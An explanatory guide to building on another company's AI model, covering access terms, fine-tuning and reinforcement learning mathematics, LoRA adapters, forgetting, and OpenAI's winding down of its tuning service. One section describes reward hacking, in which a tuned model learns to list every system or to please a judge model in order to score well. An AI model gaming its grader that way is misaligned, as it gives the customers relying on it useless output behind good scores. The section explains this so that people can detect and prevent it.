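# Building on another company's AI model: fine-tuning, distillation, keeping the weights and switching the base

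## What a company gets when it builds on a provider's model

Most companies that use advanced AI build on a model that another company trained. The provider trains the model and sells or releases access to it, and the customer uses it to make a product or an internal system. The main reason for buying is cost. Semafor's *Mustafa Suleyman’s case against open-source AI shortcuts* describes training a very large model from scratch as prohibitively expensive for most firms. Companies that can afford to train their own models also buy from others. *Meta is one of Microsoft's largest AI customers* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Meta, which trains its own models, spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year renting AI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

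A customer may get only the right to send text to a model hosted elsewhere and read the answers, or it may get the model's weights as a file that it can copy, retrain and run for as long as it has the hardware. Most commercial offers fall somewhere in between.

### The parts of the system

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, an introductory guide for developers, calls the process that creates a base model "pretraining". A customer's base model is the model it starts from, before any training of its own. Using a trained model on new input is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model and train it further. Everyone else has to go through someone who has a copy.

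Companies usually use a provider's model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which their software sends a request and receives the model's output. As Microsoft points out in the guide, a customer cannot tell from an API alone who trained the model or who operates it, and these may well be different companies. For example, Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, introduced its MAI family of models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) and named three outside services (OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten) that would offer them alongside Microsoft's own platform, Foundry. For privacy and control, the operator often matters more than the provider, because the operator's machines receive the customer's text.

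The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. The prompt is the text sent to the model with each request, including the instructions. A customer can rewrite its prompts and rebuild its harness without changing the model's weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task, usually with the customer's own examples. Some methods update all of the model's weights. Others leave those weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that holds the customer's tuning. An adapter takes little storage space, but it works only with its base model because its weights are corrections to that model's weights.

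In distillation, the customer trains a separate student model on the outputs or internal values of a teacher model. The student has its own weights and is often much smaller than the teacher. Apple's use of Google's Gemini is a prominent example. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, Microsoft distilled its Phi family from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models and made MAI-DS-R1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

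### Five ways to sort repair reports

Suppose an airline's mechanics write a short report after each repair, and the airline wants software to file each report under the right aircraft system. A report of hydraulic fluid leaking from a landing-gear actuator could go under hydraulics or landing gear. The airline has a house rule for such cases, but a general model can't apply it unless someone supplies it. The airline's archive holds years of reports that staff have already labelled, along with information it would rather not share, such as technicians' names and the fleet's fault history.

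(A language model may not be the right tool at all. Microsoft works through a similar case with support tickets, in which a team might train an ordinary classifier to predict priority and leave only the drafting of replies to a hosted language model. Suppose that the airline's reports are messy enough to need a language model.)

The simplest option is to call a model over an API. The airline writes its house rules and a few sample reports into the prompt, and its harness sends each new report to the model and files the answer. The ticket example in Microsoft's guide also starts by testing an existing model on representative, non-sensitive material. If the model does the job, the team can skip training. Real airlines also use models this way. According to a Microsoft customer story, Alaska Airlines built Alaska Inspires with Azure OpenAI, which serves OpenAI's models from Microsoft's cloud.

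With plain API access, the operator, not the airline, holds the weights, and it can withdraw the model or close the account. Every report also reaches the operator's computers in a form the model can read, so the operator is technically able to see the data and monitor how the airline uses the model. The contract determines how much the operator may look at and how long it may keep anything. The airline keeps its prompts, its harness and its archive.

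Prompts can grow long, though, and a model may still get the leaking actuator wrong. The airline could then tune a model on the provider's servers. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) explains how to do this on Foundry and lists text classification among the best uses. The customer uploads a file of example inputs paired with the desired answers, picks a base model and starts the job. It then deploys the tuned model to an endpoint, an address that its software can call. Microsoft reports that tuning cut prompts from 800–1,200 tokens (fragments of words) to 200–400, and the cost of running the model to between 0.5 and 0.7 times that of the base model. These are a seller's figures, but it is easy to see why prompts shrink. Once training has put the house rule into the weights, the airline no longer has to include it with every report.

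The customer never receives a file of weights during that procedure. The tuned model stays on the operator's machines, and the operator can switch it off. A provider can also stop offering tuning altogether, as OpenAI did when it closed its fine-tuning service. Tuning also gives the operator the airline's labelled archive, in addition to each day's reports. The terms differ between models, even on one platform. For example, MSDynamicsWorld describes a model that customers can connect to Foundry and fine-tune, and whose weights they can export to their own premises.

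A provider can also license unpublished weights to selected customers, who may train and run them under contract. Microsoft announced such licences for MAI models in November 2026. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the weights may run only in Azure. *Microsoft introduces new AI models for coding and security* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports that the offer covers certain models and is for trusted customers.

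Under a licence of this kind, the airline can train and run the weights inside the named cloud but cannot take them elsewhere. The provider can end the licence, and the cloud operator can stop the machines. Microsoft can do both. The reports need not go to the provider's model service, but they still sit on the cloud operator's hardware, and the licence and its accompanying software determine who may log the airline's use. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* likens the arrangement to open-weight models and suggests that it could offer greater security and control. Greater control for the customer is doubtful, because a customer that can run a model in only one cloud has less control than one that can run it anywhere, and the provider has more.

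An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under a licence. If the airline copies such a model to its own servers and trains it there, no outside company can turn it off, and the copy will keep running even if the provider stops publishing the model or goes bankrupt. The reports stay on the airline's servers and nobody outside can monitor how the model is used, so nobody outside will notice if an employee misuses it. The licence still binds the airline. If the airline breaches it, it could lose the legal right to use the model, even though it would still have the file.

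Many companies would rent the computers to run the weights, and the cloud operator could then cut them off. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 other companies signed an open letter in support of open-weight models, which supporters expect to reduce dependence on a handful of providers. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft is promoting its own cloud business. Open weights can do both, since a customer that leaves one provider's API still needs somewhere to run the weights.

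Finally, the airline could commission a model and own it. In June 2026, for example, Suleyman announced that Microsoft would build a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, and that the clinic would own it. The clinic provides its expertise and de-identified patient data, and Microsoft provides the underlying AI. The model is to run first in the clinic's environment and, after validation, become available to other organisations through Foundry.

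Owning a model gives a company the legal right to decide about it, but if the model runs on another company's machines, that company can still switch it off, see the data that passes through it and monitor its use. An airline that owned its model and ran it in its own data centre would hold all of those powers itself. It would first have to give the builder access to its archive, unless the builder trained the model on the airline's own systems. Suleyman's announcement leaves open whether the builder keeps a copy, and whether ownership covers the whole model or only what the builder added to an existing base.

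### Training, keeping and replacing

An airline comparing these offers needs to know whether it may train the model, whether it may keep the result, and whether it can later put a different model underneath what it has built. Sales language tends to imply that the answer to all three is yes, without distinguishing them. Frontier Tuning, for example, is Microsoft's service for adapting MAI models to a customer's work. The slogan on Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* is "Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own." Suleyman describes the customer as "building your own model", which is "controlled by you", and says the knowledge that goes into it "stays yours".

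An airline that tunes a model on a provider's servers is still renting that model, so renting and tuning are not alternatives. The airline controls what the model learns, but "controlled by you" doesn't fit easily with weights that may run only in Azure, because Microsoft controls where the model runs.

| Form of access | May the airline train the model? | May it keep the result? | Can it put another model underneath? |
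|---|---|---|---|
| API | No; it can change only prompts and harness | There are no tuned weights to keep | Yes, if the harness does not depend on one provider's features |
| Tuning on the provider's servers | Yes, by the methods on offer | Only if the service allows export | The harness can move; the tuning cannot |
| Licensed weights in a named cloud | Yes, under the contract | Inside that cloud, while the licence lasts | The harness can move if the cloud's own tools are not built into it; the tuning cannot |
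| Open-weight model | Yes, under the licence | Yes | The harness can move; the tuning cannot |
| Model built for the airline | Depends on the contract | Yes | The harness can move; the tuning cannot |

The airline with only API access has no right to train a model and no weights to keep, but it is in the best position to switch models. To switch, it adjusts its prompts, runs the new model on a few thousand reports that staff have already labelled, and compares the answers. If it tunes a model on the provider's servers instead, it gains the right to train but often gets nothing it can take elsewhere.

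A company can train an open-weight model and keep the result, but switching to a new base model is still difficult. If a much better base model comes out a year later, the airline can keep running its old tuned model indefinitely, but its tuning will not transfer, so it has to train again to benefit from the new model. Keeping the result of training also doesn't guarantee that the airline can use it. If a provider let the airline download its adapter but not the base model, the airline would have no way to run the adapter.

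A company with the right to keep a model does not necessarily have the right to train it. For example, a contract for a commissioned model could make an airline the owner but reserve all further training to the builder. The airline could run the model indefinitely, but it would not be allowed to update it after buying a new type of aircraft.

*Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports remarks by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on an earnings call in July 2026. Nadella said Microsoft is building systems that keep the harness, context and memory separate from any one family of models, so that "every model is substitutable" and a customer can carry on if a model disappears. He also said the number of customers using models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year.

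So Microsoft is selling both the ability to switch models and the means to tune one. A customer can have some of both by keeping its harness independent and tuning the model inside it, but each round of tuning adds to what it loses when it switches models. Alaska Airlines is in nearly the same position as the invented company. Microsoft AI claims that a model tuned for the airline classifies aircraft reports with 91% accuracy and beats OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at a fraction of the cost. If a later model outperforms the tuned one, Alaska Airlines can reuse its labelled reports to test the new model and, where the terms allow, to train it, but it will have to pay for the training again.

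## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model

The airline with the repair reports could train a model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it supplies reports with the correct labels and trains the model to produce those labels. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model labels the reports itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The first method requires good answers to copy, while the second requires a reliable way to score answers and a base model that already gets some of them right.

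### Supervised fine-tuning

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose the house rule is to file the leaking landing-gear actuator under "landing gear", and that each label is a single token. Given the report, the base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "hydraulics", 0.2 to "landing gear" and 0.1 to all other tokens combined.

The training software looks up the correct label and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In this case the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the model had given "landing gear" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11. For a longer answer, the software adds up the losses of the separate tokens:

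L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. At every position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones.

The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and it moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the move. At the model's output, the correct token's score gets an upward push of one minus its probability, and every other token's score gets a downward push equal to its probability, so the pushes shrink as the model improves. Here, "landing gear" gets +0.8, "hydraulics" gets −0.7 and the remaining tokens share −0.1.

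*Own Your Intelligence*, a tutorial from the cloud data company Snowflake, shows how small a fine-tuning job can be. In its example, a fictional distributor fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion weights, on 200 of its restocking decisions and holds out 20 products for testing. Training takes 60 steps of four examples each, slightly more than one pass through the data.

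Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from outside the model, so it can teach a house rule that the base model would never have produced. It will also teach the mistakes in the archive. If half the reports predate a change in the rule, the model learns a mixture of the old and new rules.

### Adapters

The most common type of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction to it:

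W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A and B are two thin matrices that hold the trained numbers, r is their rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains all 16.8 million of its numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so the software can add the two, but BA can change W₀ in only 16 independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so before training the tuned model matches the base model exactly.

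Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the computation for training an adapter at slightly more than two-thirds of that for full fine-tuning. The memory saving is larger. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it. One server can also hold many adapters alongside a single copy of the base model, which is convenient for companies that host tuned models for many customers.

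Whether an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning depends mostly on how much it has to learn. Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate for each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, adapters of sufficient rank did as well as full fine-tuning. When the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, learning slowed down. Adapters also did worse when each update used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't fix this.

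Adapters applied only to the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, did worse than adapters on the other large matrices, even with about the same number of trained weights. The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would make the comparison unfair.

In reinforcement learning, even adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the model has to absorb. A pass or fail carries at most about one bit, however long the attempt, whereas a correct answer in supervised fine-tuning provides information at every token. One of its reinforcement learning runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trained parameters,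 more than enough to store that information.

Two models with equal scores can still differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. A customer that sees no difference on its own test should therefore be cautious about assuming there is none elsewhere. For a few thousand repair reports with short labels, though, an adapter is very probably large enough.

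### Reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that the company is winding down. The customer supplies prompts and a grader. For each prompt, the service samples several answers from the model, scores each one with the grader and updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It then repeats the process on the next prompts with the slightly changed model.

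Suppose the model makes eight attempts at filing the actuator report, and the grader gives 1 for the correct system and 0 for anything else. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is about 0.433. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

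In its simplest form, the loss for one attempt y is −A · log p(y | x), where A is the advantage. This is the supervised loss, except that the model wrote y itself and the advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. The update makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failed ones less likely.

| Passes out of eight | Average score | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
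|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to penalise |

If no attempt passes, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that report. The grader never gives the model the correct answer. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts pass, but then there is little left to learn.

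This is why the base model must already succeed sometimes. If it files a certain type of report correctly once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a pass. If it succeeds one time in four, about 90% of groups will contain both passes and failures. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve by this method. To avoid this, the airline could start with supervised fine-tuning on labelled reports and move to reinforcement learning once the model gets some of them right.

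A grader that gives partial credit also helps, because eight wrong answers can still get different scores. In its worked example, OpenAI trains a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model's verdict (yes, no or needs review) exactly matches the reference. For the other half, a second model rates the explanation from 0 to 1. An answer with the right verdict and an explanation rated 0.75 scores 0.875.

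OpenAI suggests starting with only several dozen to a few hundred examples. Experts need to agree on what counts as correct, and OpenAI advises checking whether they reach the same answer when they work independently. If two experienced mechanics would file the same report differently, the grader will sometimes give a low score to a sensible answer.

### Turning a workflow into a training environment

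Filing a report takes one answer, but many jobs take several steps. Suppose the airline wants the model to look up an aircraft's fault history, apply the house rules, file the report and open a follow-up job if the same part has failed before. The airline can't let a half-trained model make eight attempts at that in the live maintenance system, so it needs a training environment. This is software that sets the tasks, responds to the model's actions and scores the outcome.

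The tasks would come from the archive. Each would contain a real report and the records as they stood before anyone dealt with it. The grader would use the staff's eventual decision, which would be hidden from the model. The environment would also contain copies of the tools, such as a search function and a form for opening jobs, connected to a test database that resets before every attempt, and it would limit the number of steps. The grader could check the finished records, the model's tool calls, or both. The airline would keep some tasks out of training for the final test.

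Prime Intellect, which sells hosted reinforcement learning, expects an enterprise to supply its workflows, tests and real or mock data. Customers can choose from more than 2,500 existing environments or have one built, and they can record the tuned model's work in production for later training. The airline would probably spend most of its effort on the environment. A training run needs only a short configuration file, but someone has to define a correctly handled repair in enough detail for a program to check it. Differences between the test database and the live system can also cause errors, because the model will learn to work with the test database.

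### NVIDIA's demonstration

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and the Nemotron family of open-weight models, has published a tutorial describing a complete training run on Prime Intellect's service. The base model, Nemotron 3 Nano, was trained to solve maths problems with the help of a Python tool. It scored 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 100 steps, each with eight attempts at each of four problems, for a total of 3,200 attempts. On 32 problems not used in training, accuracy rose from 21.9% (7 correct) to 90.6% (29 correct). Twenty-three problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The whole exercise cost less than $5.

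The seller reported these figures, but luck alone is very unlikely to produce 23 improvements and only one decline. The size of the gain is much less certain. With only 32 problems and one attempt at each, a standard 95% interval for the final accuracy is about 76% to 97%.

What the model learned is less clear. According to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Nemotron 3 Nano, the company had already given the model reinforcement learning on maths and multi-step tool use. The tutorial then tested it with extended reasoning switched off and a limit of five turns, in an environment that normally allows 100. In NVIDIA's example of an early failure, the model had to find x when 2⁸ = 4ˣ. It failed because it used up its five turns calling tools that the environment did not support and never gave an answer, not because it got the algebra wrong. After training, it made one tool call and answered correctly.

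At least part of the gain therefore came from learning to use this environment's tools and finish in time. Customers often want that kind of adaptation, but a clearer prompt or a higher limit might have fixed some of the same failures without training, and the tutorial doesn't compare these options. It also doesn't test whether the model got worse at anything else. NVIDIA calls the task a "hello world" example, the programmer's term for a first exercise.

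### What the model forgets

Training on repair reports changes weights that the model also uses for other work, so the model can get worse at tasks missing from the training data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An airline that uses its model only to file reports may not need it to program well, but does need it to follow the formatting instructions that the harness depends on. If the airline trains an adapter, it can at least send all other work to the unmodified base model.

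Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as common sense, instruction following and programming. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of the model's earlier ability, especially when the new task was maths.

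Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They tested this on a small network that had to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit. Supervised fine-tuning forced the network to copy one arbitrary choice among the correct digits, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct digits it already favoured.

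The researchers measured how far a model had moved with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the base and tuned models give to the same answers. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two correct answers and the tuned model splits it 60/40, the divergence is about 0.02. At 90/10, it is about 0.51. Divergence on the new task alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

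The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not by itself determine how much a model forgets. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights, and attributed the advantage to training on the model's own current outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on examples generated once by the base model did not match this advantage, but using fresh examples generated at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then did less well on the new task.

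Work from 2026 mostly supports the difference between the methods but casts doubt on KL divergence as the explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that their reinforcement-trained model kept more of its earlier ability even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger. They tested only one model, with three billion weights, and ran reinforcement learning on top of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't clean. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher divergence accompanied more forgetting on one dataset but often less on another, though with only six data points per combination of model and task. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that preventing forgetting in robot-control models required a large pretrained model and a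 LoRA adapter as well as reinforcement learning.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of how correct examples can harm a model. It analyses a simplified classifier with two possible answers, each of which has several equally good wordings. If the examples favour one wording more strongly for one answer than for the other, supervised fine-tuning strengthens that wording and can make the classifier give wrong answers on a task it had mastered. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct wording doesn't have this effect in the same analysis. An airline's archive could well have this flaw, for instance if staff always write "landing gear" in full but use "hydraulics", "hydraulic system" and "HYD" interchangeably. The proof covers only the simplified classifier, but making the labels consistent takes little work.

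Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting. However, most of the language models in these experiments had eight billion weights or fewer, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know how the largest models behave. A customer that prefers supervised fine-tuning can still limit forgetting by mixing general material into its training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this with the model's own outputs. In its hardest test, a model that learned a series of tasks lost 13.93 points on the earlier ones with ordinary training and 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget.

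*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes tuning NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on a mix that included some of the data NVIDIA had used to train the model and text generated by the unmodified model. Most customers can't get a provider's training data, but they need only the model itself to generate text.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a model to learn from examples without a grader. The researchers put a worked example in the model's prompt so that it can act as a teacher, then train the same model to do as well without the example. This produced higher accuracy on new tasks and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

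### How a grader can be gamed

Reinforcement fine-tuning makes whatever the grader scores highly more likely, whether or not the customer wanted it. Suppose the airline's grader searches each answer for the name of the correct system. An answer that lists every system on the aircraft will always pass. The base model might rarely write such an answer, but if one appears in a group where the other seven attempts fail, it gets an advantage of +2.65. After enough updates, the model may list every system every time, which would earn a perfect score but make its filing useless. Researchers call this reward hacking.

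An unbalanced archive can have a similar effect. If 80% of the reports concern hydraulics, a model that always answers "hydraulics" scores 0.8 without using the reports at all. It may also keep giving that answer, because when all eight attempts at a landing-gear report give the same wrong answer, all the advantages are zero and training does not correct the model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises customers to balance the data or give rare cases more weight.

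Reinforcement learning can also reward lucky guesses. A model that guesses between only two systems will be right about half the time, and the update then strengthens the whole attempt, including any faulty reasoning. OpenAI recommends more categories or open-ended answers, which make a guess less likely to be right.

When a second model judges the answers, the tuned model may learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly. In OpenAI's security example, an answer with the wrong verdict can still score up to 0.5 if the judge rates the explanation highly, so a fluent defence of a wrong verdict could get the same total score as a correct verdict with a worthless explanation. OpenAI's service reports each grader's score separately, which makes the problem easier to spot. OpenAI also advises customers to test the judge on sample answers before relying on it.

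Some faults arise because the grader doesn't check everything the model was told to do. The prompt in NVIDIA's demonstration told the model to do all calculations in Python, but the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that ignored the instruction and got the right result would have received full marks. This hardly matters in a maths exercise, but it would if an airline told its model to check the fault history before filing and then graded only the filing.

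Scores on held-out examples may not reveal any of this, because the same grader usually produces them. OpenAI's service keeps the three versions of the model with the highest validation scores, and if the grader is faulty, those could be the versions that exploit it most. NVIDIA suggests reading a few attempts with high, middling and low scores to check whether the better scores reflect better work. The airline could also have its mechanics file a few hundred new reports without seeing the model's answers, then compare their answers with the model's. It should also test the model on other tasks, since habits learned from a faulty grader can spread to them.

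## Tuning services and whether the result can be taken away

Where the airline can run its tuned model depends on whether the tuning service gives it the weights as a file. OpenAI kept the weights, and it is now closing its tuning service.

### How OpenAI closed its service

In May 2025, OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to organisations that had verified their identity, on a single model, o4-mini (*Fine-tuning updates*). This was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) that customers could tune. OpenAI reported that an early tester, Accordance, had improved performance on tax and accounting work by 40%, and it offered a 50% discount to customers that shared their datasets. It never added a second model for this method to the public service. The last step in OpenAI's guide is to deploy the tuned model through the standard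 API, so the customer gets a model name to call but no model file.

OpenAI then withdrew the service in steps. On 22 April 2026 it announced that o4-mini, and every model that customers had tuned from it, would shut down on 23 October. On 7 May it stopped taking tuning jobs from organisations that had never tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped taking them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

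OpenAI probably shut down tuned o4-mini on 23 October as planned. OpenAI's *Deprecations* still listed that date in August, and by 18 November the model was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, with no new date given there. The list isn't fully reliable, because one speech model that OpenAI had recorded as shut down in July was back on it in November, with a shutdown date in January 2027. If o4-mini did shut down on time, reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI ended almost eleven weeks before the official last day for new jobs, since no other model supported it.

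Supervised fine-tuning has lasted slightly longer. In the summer of 2026, a member of OpenAI's developer forum worked out in the thread *Deprecation notice* that four tunable models would be left after October: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that all four would shut down on 14 January 2027. Tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models. A customer that trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. After that, it seems, no model tuned on the public platform will run on OpenAI's standard API.

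That announcement also gave customers less notice than OpenAI's policy promises, which is at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. GPT-5 got six months' notice but the four tunable models got only three, and OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in its list. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a member had told worried customers in May to expect six months' notice for GPT-4.1. That was a sensible reading of the policy, but a customer that planned around it now has three months less than expected.

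Even the original promise was ambiguous. OpenAI told customers that their tuned models would run until the base model was "deprecated", but it calls a model deprecated from the day it announces the retirement, not the day it switches the model off. Under a literal reading, tuned GPT-4.1 models could have stopped on 14 October, but OpenAI uses the later switch-off date. A company that negotiates its own contract would do better to ask for a specific date than to rely on the word "deprecated".

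### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that require tuning. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the tailored alternative to a "store-bought suit".

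This is plausible for a good deal of supervised fine-tuning, since a customer would not need to tune a new model to follow a format that an old one ignored. It explains less about reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI had recommended for specialist problems that need advanced reasoning. OpenAI also contributed to the falling demand, because by May 2026 the newest models that customers could tune on its public platform were a year old. A customer choosing between tuning GPT-4.1 and prompting GPT-5.5 might well choose GPT-5.5, but might have preferred to tune it if that had been possible.

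Customers offered their own explanations for the closure. One, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI was saving money, and complained that the closure removed much of the appeal of its services. Another suspected a chip shortage and did not expect tuning to return until OpenAI's new data centres were running. Both are guesses, but training and hosting many separate models for small customers does use hardware and staff that OpenAI could put to other work.

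Sawers also reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI, thinks customers have split into two groups. A few companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, with their own specialists and chips. Everyone else has moved to improving the harness. If he is right, the customers that cared most about tuning had already outgrown a self-serve product. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell to the second group, so both have an interest in this account.

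### What large customers may still get

OpenAI's notices concern "self-serve" fine-tuning, so private deals may still be possible. OpenAI says publicly that, in some cases, developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask the sales team. OpenAI does not promise this option, publishes no price with the offer, and does not specify whether it covers tuned versions.

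The other possibility is a model that OpenAI trains together with the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) promoted such a programme for large customers. In May 2026 OpenAI updated that announcement with a note about the end of the fine-tuning platform. The note covers only the platform, so it is unclear whether the custom programme still takes customers. A large airline could ask about both arrangements, but a small one should plan as if neither exists.

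### OpenAI's models on Azure

The same OpenAI models last longer in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft first ends new training and later switches off the tuned models that customers have already made. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) said in February that tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models would run until 31 March 2027. Tuned GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models would run for a year after new training ended.

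Microsoft's retirement schedule allows less time for GPT-4.1. Training will end no earlier than 14 April 2027, and tuned models will stop working on 14 October 2027, at most six months later. Tuned GPT-4.1 models will still run nine months longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI.

An OpenAI customer can't gain those nine months by moving its tuned model to Azure, because it has no file to move. It would have to upload its archive there and train again, although Microsoft says existing OpenAI code will work. This option ended early for GPT-4o and its mini version, because Microsoft accepted new tuning customers for them only until 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI began to close its own service.

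Customers that wait too long can face a similar restriction with ordinary models. Once Microsoft marks a model as deprecated, only an Azure subscription that has already deployed that exact version can create new deployments of it. A new subscription does not get this right, even if another subscription at the same company has it. After Microsoft retires the model, every request to it returns the error "410 Gone". Tuned models have their own schedule, so an airline that also wants an untuned version, for comparison or as a fallback, needs to track both schedules.

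Azure also offered reinforcement fine-tuning more widely than OpenAI did. In April 2026, Microsoft let customers start training jobs for OpenAI's o4-mini from 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026), six days before OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on its own API. Microsoft's documentation from May listed o4-mini as generally available for reinforcement fine-tuning and GPT-5 as a private preview, which some subscriptions could not use. Azure pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest version or resume training, but a resumed job has no further spending limit.

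Azure customers can copy a tuned model to other regions and subscriptions within the same tenant, the account that covers a whole organisation. They can train the copy further, and it remains if they delete the original. Copying protects the airline against its own mistakes and perhaps against trouble in one region, but not against Microsoft retiring the model, since every copy stays in Azure.

### Claude, Gemini and Nova

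In May 2026, Sawers reported that businesses could still tune other closed models. They could tune Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several providers, and Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's equivalent. In both cases, the cloud company trains and runs the tuned model. Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of these models, so an adapter alone would be useless to the customer.

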